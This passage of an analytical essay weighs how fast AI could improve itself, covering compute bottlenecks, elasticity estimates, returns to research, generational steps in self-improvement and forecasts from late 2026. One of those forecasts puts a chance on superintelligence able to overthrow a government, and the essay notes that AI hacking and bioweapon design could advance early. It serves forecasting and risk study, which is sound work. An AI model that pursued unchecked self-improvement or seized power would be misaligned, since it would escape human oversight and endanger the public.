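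Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases his argument on that doubt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that companies train models skill by skill, with one practice environment for web browsers and another for spreadsheets, whereas people don't rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if AI will soon learn on the job as people do, this preparation is pointless, and if it won't, human-level AI is not close. He describes a biologist who spends part of her day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next task differs again, and nobody would build a training pipeline for each.

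Some people tell Patel that skill-by-skill training need only produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies could then work out how to learn efficiently. He finds this "super implausible" because the copies would lack a child's ability to learn, yet would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

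Patel's argument proves less than he wants, because inventors don't need the abilities they build into machines. The people who designed AlphaZero could not play Go at its level. One commenter on his essay replies that AI only has to speed up ordinary research, so that the remaining work might take one to three years instead of five to fifteen. Patel also reads too much into the companies' spending, since a firm that expects to automate research in 2028 still has to serve customers who use spreadsheets today. But nothing since he wrote the essay has shown him wrong about how models learn, and GPT-6 Astra's poor results on the tax assignments fit his account.

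If AI found an efficient way to learn, the hard domains would become much easier to automate. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. Forethought relies on this distinction when it predicts that a learning method developed on digital tasks would also work on physical ones. A thousand people in each job could then wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. Companies may refuse to share what they know, but an AI company could pay them or train a private version that their competitors can't use. Forethought expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

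Sceptics quoted by Transformer doubt that progress on digital tasks would carry over to physical ones. They point out that self-driving cars also improved through simulated practice and still took decades, because safety limits the pace of road testing. Those cars used far less efficient learning methods than the one Forethought imagines, so the precedent is weaker than it looks. But the camera plan needs a thousand people who do the job, which rules out Tlingit because it has too few speakers. And no learning method can speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for decades.

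### If AI research raced ahead

If AI research did advance much faster than other domains, most outsiders would notice very little at first. Companies use new systems internally before they sell them, and Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could happen out of public view. People watching AI's progress in hospitals, on building sites or in small languages would see the gradual, uneven progress that Wei describes. Slow progress in those areas would not be reassuring, because observers could not infer from it how fast AI research was moving inside the companies.

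Some abilities would advance with AI research. Forethought expects companies to train AI on software engineering, mathematics and computer security during an intelligence explosion, because these skills carry over to AI research. The first effects outside AI research might therefore include AI becoming much better at breaking into computers. Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep up, since AI can speed up both attack and defence. They worry more about biology. AI could help design a virus as quickly as a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

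They also mention a more comforting possibility, that AI becomes superhuman in a few domains long before it is superhuman in general. Society would then have time to respond, though it would face AI with superhuman hacking ability in the meantime.

By Forethought's estimates, the whole process would take about two years once AI matched people at research, with roughly one year for the explosion and up to one more for AI to learn most work in competitive industries. If the takeoff counts as complete only when AI has learned those jobs, it would not be fast by the definition used here, but it would be much shorter than Wei's decade. The data shortage that Reed and Forethought both take seriously comes mainly before those two years, so it could delay an explosion for a long time without slowing it once it began.

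## Do experiments set the pace?

Wei's third premise is that an AI researcher with all the data it needed would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. His forecast of a decade depends mainly on this premise.

Some delays in research are easier to shorten than others. At an AI company, an experiment may have to wait because other teams are using the chips, and the company can shorten that wait by paying for more chips. The training run may then take months, but better engineering can speed it up. A biologist has to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover, and neither money nor engineering helps much. Wei's two examples, a cure for cancer and the training of GPT-10, come from opposite ends of this range.

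### Thinking and computing power

Economists treat AI research as having two inputs, thinking (by people or AI) and computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one can replace the other. If σ is 2 and researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips, a company will use about 20% more computing power per researcher. If σ is zero, it will keep the same ratio regardless of prices, much as a taxi needs one driver no matter how cheap cars become.

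The standard formula assumes that this elasticity is constant:

Y = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of research, E is the computing power for experiments, T is the amount of thinking, and a is the weight of experiments, between 0 and 1. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

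Y = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/T)

If E and T both start at 1, Y is also 1. Ten times as much thinking raises Y to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. As thinking increases without limit, the second term approaches zero and Y approaches 2. Adding researchers without adding chips can therefore at most double the pace.

If σ is 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.5√E + 0.5√T)², and a hundred times as much thinking raises the pace thirtyfold. At any elasticity of 1 or more, additional thinking can raise the pace without limit. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^a × T^(1−a).

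The table shows how much faster research goes with equal weights and fixed computing power.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

If Wei's factor of two to five is the most that better thinking can add, it corresponds to an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7. That is close to economists' estimates elsewhere. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87 across other studies. Wei's figure is therefore reasonable if AI research resembles manufacturing.

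The equal weights are only an assumption. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speedup from unlimited thinking is 1 divided by the weight on experiments, so if that weight were one tenth, research could speed up tenfold.

We can't tell from the acceleration so far which row of the table is right. METR's figures imply that AI is multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. With equal weights, that speedup would require about six times as much thinking if the elasticity is 0.5, and three times as much if it is 1. Both increases are believable. The rows differ greatly only after thinking has increased a hundredfold or more.

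### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. They then estimated how much the computing power per employee changed when computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

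In their first specification, the research input is raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and computing power per employee rose even faster. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so thinking and computing power would be good substitutes and there would be no ceiling.

Their second specification counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest model comes to need a hundred times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times more. If companies keep paying for such experiments as they become more expensive relative to wages, researchers are probably a poor replacement for them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking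 is useless without more large experiments.

So the answer depends on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments near the frontier, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which. The first specification has better data behind it. But if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely.

Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, the most important part of the data. They assumed that it was always one third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which they admit could make that estimate badly wrong.

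*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 10% of the company's research and development computing power went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training, rather than a third as much. Part of the gap between the estimates may come from different definitions of "training". Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the ratio had stayed constant over the decade, but nobody has shown that it did.

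In a robustness check that calculated chip prices differently, Whitfill and Wu's first specification gave an elasticity of 0.89 instead of 2.58. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, which is around 300 times with equal weights. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1.

### What later work adds

Later papers have mostly borrowed or assumed an elasticity rather than measured one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from Epoch AI's economic model. His elasticity describes how well different tasks in AI research can replace one another, and he explicitly leaves out computing power for experiments. His 0.61 therefore doesn't support Wei's premise.

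*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes in its main version that better algorithms depend only on computing power for experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. If human researchers are included as a second input, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead. These figures show what the assumption would imply, but they don't test it.

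Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates "inconclusive". In a METR research note (2026), two of them write that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of the bottlenecks they considered, including experiments. METR's staff likewise saw no sign at Anthropic that computing power would become a significant bottleneck within a year. This observation is compatible with a low elasticity, because the ceiling applies to a fixed stock of chips, and AI companies are still adding to theirs quickly.

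This growth may become harder to sustain. Epoch AI expects computing power to grow more slowly as investments get larger, because lead times will be longer. Companies could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips, but that would leave a smaller share for experiments. AIs that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

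We could learn more from a direct experiment than from another decade of company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Since people are expensive, AI agents could stand in for some of the researchers. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be about AI research rather than factories.

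### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought argues that even if the factory estimates are right about factories, they are too low for AI research. The estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to make better use of whatever input is abundant. A factory might take decades to do this, but fast AI researchers might take days or weeks.

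These are good reasons to doubt the estimates, but they don't establish the right number, which depends on what extra thinking could do with a fixed stock of chips.

AI could choose experiments better by dropping weak ideas before testing them, stopping failing runs early and designing tests that answer several questions at once. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. That exceeds Wei's upper figure, although eight guesses are weak evidence. The amount of waste limits this gain. If researchers learn nothing from nine experiments in ten, perfect selection could make the same chips ten times as productive, but after that there would be no bad experiments left to avoid. Today's models are also weakest at this kind of judgement.

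Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. A training method that helps a small model may also help one a thousand times larger, and testing it on the small model takes a thousandth of the computing power. Extrapolation works well for changes whose benefits are similar at every size. But Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and confirm. Epoch AI similarly suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale.

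Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms have brought gains of about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. Over four years, those gains compound to fivefold for the small models and 39-fold for the largest. Someone who tested only small models would have badly underestimated how much the new algorithms help large ones, and might have rejected some of them.

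Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training computing power T (not the T for thinking in the earlier formula) times the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If T is fixed at 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but improving A further has no effect without more chips. A brilliant researcher with a fixed stock of chips would then hit a limit that no choice of experiments could remove. Real progress is probably less extreme, but the closer it comes to this case, the stronger Wei's argument is.

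Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are now possible. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a strong argument against the extreme view that thinking is useless without more full-size experiments. It is weaker against Wei, because the number of researchers and the total computing power for smaller experiments both grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for the shortage.

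Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a company can train a model of the same quality with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Forethought thinks this undermines the whole argument for a ceiling, which assumes that a vital input stays fixed. AI that improves software would increase both the amount of thinking and the number of experiments.

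In other words, the chips stay the same but E in the formula keeps rising. How far it can rise depends on the kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already achieves 50% of its chip's potential, which can improve at most twofold. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. The historical record is also hard to interpret because software efficiency improved while computing power was growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because of the extra computing power.

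Some improvements may not need large experiments. Better instructions and tools can make an existing model more useful without retraining it, and mathematical analysis can sometimes show that one algorithm is faster than another. Forethought points out that only one of these approaches has to succeed. However, they may not all produce the same improvements, and better tools cannot replace a new training method if the model is unable to use them.

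Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times the present pace implausible and one below thirty somewhat implausible, which would put the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It also gives a 10% to 40% chance that software gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power could happen within a year on existing hardware. These numbers are based on conversations with AI researchers and a list of things that abundant thinking might do. Wei's figure of five is also a personal estimate, and neither side has measured the ceiling. The difference matters because a decade of progress would take four months at thirty times the present pace, but two years at five times.

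### Waiting for a training run

Training each new generation of AI could take months even with plenty of chips, and Forethought treats this as a separate obstacle. If reaching superintelligence took ten generations and each needed a three-month run, training alone would take two and a half years. More intelligent researchers would reduce that time only if they shortened the runs or needed fewer of them.

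They might well do so. If each generation made training twice as efficient and the company used the whole gain to save time, the runs would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and all ten would fit into six months. But any gain used to save time can't also be used to train a better model. If the company split each doubling evenly between the two (on a logarithmic scale), the ten runs would take about ten months.

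The shorter schedule also requires researchers to make discoveries much faster than they do now. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a doubling takes seven to eight months. In the example, researchers would have to find the first doubling within three months and the next within six weeks. Training runs therefore stop being a serious delay only if automated research has already sped up considerably.

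Research continues during a training run. The previous model can keep working on experiments, and a company can improve a finished model through post-training, which often takes less time than training a new one. Training time is a good reason to doubt a takeoff that lasts days, but a much weaker reason to expect one that lasts a decade.

### Cells and patients

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. In February 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the system the question before publishing their answer, and within two days it listed the same explanation as its leading hypothesis. Parts of the answer were already in the literature, so comparing two days with a decade overstates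 the speedup.

The system saved time on forming the hypothesis, but not on the experiments that had shown it to be true. Penadés recognised the right answer because his team had already done those experiments. Another laboratory given the same list of promising hypotheses would still have had to grow the bacteria to test them.

Drug development has the same problem on a longer timescale. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. By its own account, the company went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, which is fast for the industry. It then took more than three years to get from the candidate to the results of a mid-stage trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. The results were encouraging, but longer and larger trials are needed to establish whether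 the drug is safe and effective.

AI could still save years by picking drugs that are more likely to work, since most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. It might also find patients sooner or identify early signs of success. But if a trial has to show that patients live five years longer, it has to run for five years, and Wei is right that intelligence alone would not remove that wait.

Slow experiments in other fields wouldn't necessarily slow AI research, since training the next language model doesn't require the result of a cancer trial. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In their model, only the narrow ones determine whether algorithmic progress can keep accelerating on its own. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while most of the drugs it had designed were still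 in trials.

The comparison between GPT-10 and a cure for cancer also leaves out a difference between their experiments. An AI experiment is a computation, so a better algorithm can make the next one faster or cheaper, but a better drug-design program doesn't make cells divide or patients age any faster.

AI research depends on the physical world for chips and electricity. If software gains on existing chips ran out, further progress would have to wait for new factories, power plants and data centres. Those take years to build, though less time than many drugs take to reach patients.

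## When a self-improvement loop speeds itself up

How far AI could improve before it needed new factories depends on whether each software improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose AI took over all the research at one company and made progress three times as fast. If the pace then stayed the same, a decade's progress would still take more than three years. For progress to keep speeding up, each gain has to shorten the wait for the next one of the same size, even though researchers have already made the easiest discoveries.

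### The condition for a runaway

Economists express this balance as a single number, r, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, who now get through the work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the one before, is therefore:

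2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers need 35% longer to do it. If r is 1, the research needed doubles along with the number of researchers, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 1.2, the research needed grows only 1.78-fold, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

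| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 100% | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 11 days | 6 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but years of progress can shrink to months even when r is lower. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, by an estimate discussed below, so ten doublings would take five years at the present pace. If full automation cuts the first doubling to one month and r is exactly 1, ten doublings take ten months. Even with r at 0.7, the first four doublings take under seven months instead of two years, though each takes longer than the last and the pace is roughly back to today's by the seventh. For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up from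 automation as a separate quantity from r.

The curves in the five-domain example are special cases of this formula. Linear growth corresponds to an r of 0.5 and yearly doubling to an r of 1. The hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling took half as long as the last, has an infinite r because it requires that doublings never get harder. It shows what feedback can do, but real research is unlikely to come close to it.

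The formula leaves out the time it takes to train each new model and the computing power that experiments need, which might impose a ceiling. It also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If they duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number raises output by only about 40%, the 89% in the table becomes 94% and the 135% becomes 116%. Duplication weakens both the acceleration and the slowdown, but the dividing line between them stays at r = 1, as long as r is estimated from past data in which researchers also duplicated work.

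Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It counts extra AI researchers but not smarter ones. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, although AI could help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that a loop including chip design and production would very likely accelerate eventually, even if software alone could not sustain an explosion. The early stages of such a loop would be much slower because it would have to wait for factories.

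### Estimating r from past progress

In their 2025 Forethought paper on whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out whether r is above 1. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. They used the number of human researchers in a field as a proxy for effort, and measured efficiency by how much less computing power a given level of performance needed each year.

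For language models, they started from an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months, which they thought was too slow because it leaves out improvements in post-training. The cost of running a model of fixed quality had halved about every 3.6 months, but they thought that rate was too fast because chips also got cheaper. They settled on a doubling time of about six months. This means r is above 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double, and they concluded that it probably does.

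This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The eight-month estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled once a year, a six-month doubling of efficiency would give an r of 2, but a 14-month doubling would give 0.86. The result depends just as much on what counts as effort. If computing power for experiments drove progress and grew fivefold a year, effort would have doubled about every five months, and even a six-month doubling of efficiency would give an r of only about 0.86. The same record of progress is therefore consistent with a loop that speeds up or one that slows down.

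Eth and Davidson point out that their measure doesn't count new abilities, which have done more than efficiency to make AI useful, so r could also be higher than they estimate. Their evidence is a good reason to take a software explosion seriously, but r is too uncertain to assume it is above 1.

### Growth in steps

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies release models one at a time. The philosopher Toby Ord examined what difference this makes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. That delay is short enough to ignore, but the corresponding delay in AI, which Ord calls the generation time, may last months or years.

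In continuous equations like those behind the hyperbolic curve, strong enough feedback takes capability to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord shows that it cannot happen if each generation takes the same amount of time, however large the improvements, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

For example, suppose each new system's capability is the previous system's capability plus the square of that capability, and a generation takes six months. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over two years. If the same rule is written as a continuous equation, capability reaches infinity after six months, when the generation-by-generation sequence has reached 2.

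A singularity is possible only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year, and even a fixed gain per generation would add up without limit. In practice, some step will stop getting shorter. Growth may still be faster than exponential after that, but it cannot reach a singularity. Ord therefore treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, which standard models mostly overlook, as a mainstream possibility.

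Across a chain of successive systems, the loop can behave in several ways:

- It fizzles if each system's improvement is a fixed fraction of the previous one, because the total gain then approaches a limit.
- It grows exponentially if each system is better than the last by the same percentage and generations take the same time.
- It grows faster than exponentially if the percentage keeps rising or the generations keep getting shorter.

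This result is less reassuring than it may sound, because Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity, and capability in the example still rises 1,806-fold in two years. The larger steps also affect Wei's argument, because one generation can master domains of different difficulty together if the gap between generations is larger than the gap between the domains. In the five-domain example, the two hardest domains needed capabilities of 8 and 16. The system at 6 would have mastered the first three domains, and its successor at 42 would master the last two simultaneously. Ord warns that larger jumps per release would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Companies could reduce the jumps by updating models between major training runs, but only if they released or at least tested the updated versions.

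### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper listed in METR's *Notes*, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to keep acceleration going on its own. Two months later, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated from "our best current data" that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and to reach narrow superintelligence in fields such as formal mathematics. But he doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause a sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

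Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' work on internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes from January to July 2026, and July's results were no better than the average for the whole period. An extrapolation from benchmark scores would have given GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 11 hours, 44 times as long. Naam also notes that, in Anthropic's figures, AI helped with or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

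This evidence shows that AI cannot yet do research alone, but it shows much less about how strong the loop would be if AI could. A figure such as 5 to 10 depends on how much research improves when the AI improves, and on how much harder each new discovery is than the last. The effect of better AI on research changes greatly as AI takes on more of the work.

Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining human work slows the loop. Suppose AI does 70% of the research at ten times human speed, and a software improvement then doubles that speed. Research as a whole becomes only 10% faster, because people still do the other 30% at their old pace. If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 78% more research, so a 10% speedup is far too small to keep up. If AI does 90% of the work, the same improvement makes research 31% faster, which is still too little. If AI does 99%, research becomes 83%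 faster, which is more than the 78% needed. A loop can therefore be as weak as Naam estimates today and still run away once automation is nearly complete.

If his figure is meant to describe fully automated research, it requires a very low r. An r of 1 is just enough to keep the loop's pace steady, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would have an r between 0.1 and 0.2. With an r that low and efficiency doubling every six months, research effort would have had to double roughly every three to five weeks, which is faster than any company hires. A shortfall this large is more believable if most of the gains credited to software really came from growing computing power, or if future discoveries will be much harder than past ones. Either could be true, but OpenAI's task records don't measure either one.

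Naam published his estimate before METR's November assessment, which found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before and credited AI with most of the increase. His response later that month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but argues that much of this was catching up with competitors. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but spending also pays for staff and experiments, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

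In the November article, Google's models had an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes on internal tasks. OpenAI's had one of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

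Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If that difference accounts for a factor of ten, OpenAI's 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement. But Naam is right that benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

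Naam and METR also measure different things. A model that works alone for only 15 minutes can still be a very useful assistant, so Naam's data are strong evidence against the view that AI research is already nearly autonomous, but weaker evidence against METR's finding that AI assistance has sped up that research.

### When slow domains slow the loop

The estimates of r come mostly from tasks with clear measures of performance, such as recognising images, predicting text or playing Go. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition but every four to six months in translation. If research effort doubled once a year in both fields, r would be 0.75 for image recognition and between 2 and 3 for translation. In a study of algorithms in general, nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved over several decades.

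AI research involves many kinds of work, so its overall r depends on how their gains combine. Suppose faster kernels have an r of 0.3 and better training methods an r of 0.9. A kernel that runs twice as fast and a method that needs half the computing power together make training four times as efficient. Because the gains multiply, their returns add up to 1.2, as long as researchers keep splitting their effort in the same proportions. The loop then speeds up, even though neither kind of work could keep it accelerating alone.

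Now suppose kernels reach the limit of what the chips can do. The combined r falls to 0.9, so each doubling takes 8% longer than the one before, and progress gradually slows instead of accelerating. Past data would not show the slowdown in advance, because the combined r was 1.2 until the kernels stopped improving.

The effect is much larger if progress needs both kinds of work equally. Suppose a better model requires both better training methods and better judgement about which results to trust, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If judgement has an r of 0.3, each doubling takes about five times as long as the last, however quickly the training methods improve. Wei's gradient of difficulty would produce the slow takeoff he predicts in this case, which requires that the hard domain be necessary to AI research and have no substitute.

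Speaking Tlingit meets neither condition, so its difficulty affects only the order in which AI masters domains. Research judgement might meet both. Lambert's frictions, such as agents that all try the same ideas, would matter for the same reason. Some domains could enter the loop later. If software gains ran out and further progress required more chips, construction and robotics, which had hardly mattered before, would begin to limit the pace.

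The returns also determine how long AI takes to work through domains of increasing difficulty. In the five-domain example, if capability rises in proportion to software efficiency and the first doubling takes a year, AI masters the fifth domain after 6.6 years when r is 0.7 and after 3.4 years when r is 1.2. AI masters the domains in the same order in both cases, but the gap between the fourth and fifth is about two and a half years in the first case and eight and a half months in the second.

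### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's report led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. In August, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had shortened its timelines only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In its next update, published on 10 November, five days after METR's report, the group forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

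They reached this forecast by several methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they restricted their full model to scenarios in which AI was already multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, it gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly.

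The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's estimate for the company. Even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters were right to revise a model that had failed so badly, but the failure is also a reason to trust its next predictions less. They say they rushed the update and may have made modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

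At the low end of METR's range, an overall acceleration of 1.3, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, so a low-end result would match at least one earlier forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic complaining that the redacted report "is missing too much".

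Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky, also became more alarmed. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel summarises Christiano's view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows development, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is consistent with his earlier position, since he had argued that weaker systems would come first and had never ruled out rapid progress.

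The lectures behind this forecast predict much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates its own research. Christiano (2026) sets out the forecast in full in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Part of his case is an analogy with mathematics. He argued that AI had brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning followed. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he conceded that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power. These differences matter most for Wei's argument, because mathematics has excellent verifiers and checking a proof needs no large training runs. The advances in mathematics show how quickly a domain can change, but they do not establish that AI research will be next.

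Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa predicted that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032, using a model based on the AI Futures Project's but with only eight parameters. In June, Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gave a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2034. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Kwa and Alexander wrote before METR's report.

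| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, as summarised by Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
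| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Wei | Mid-2025 | How long self-improvement takes to unfold | Probably a decade |

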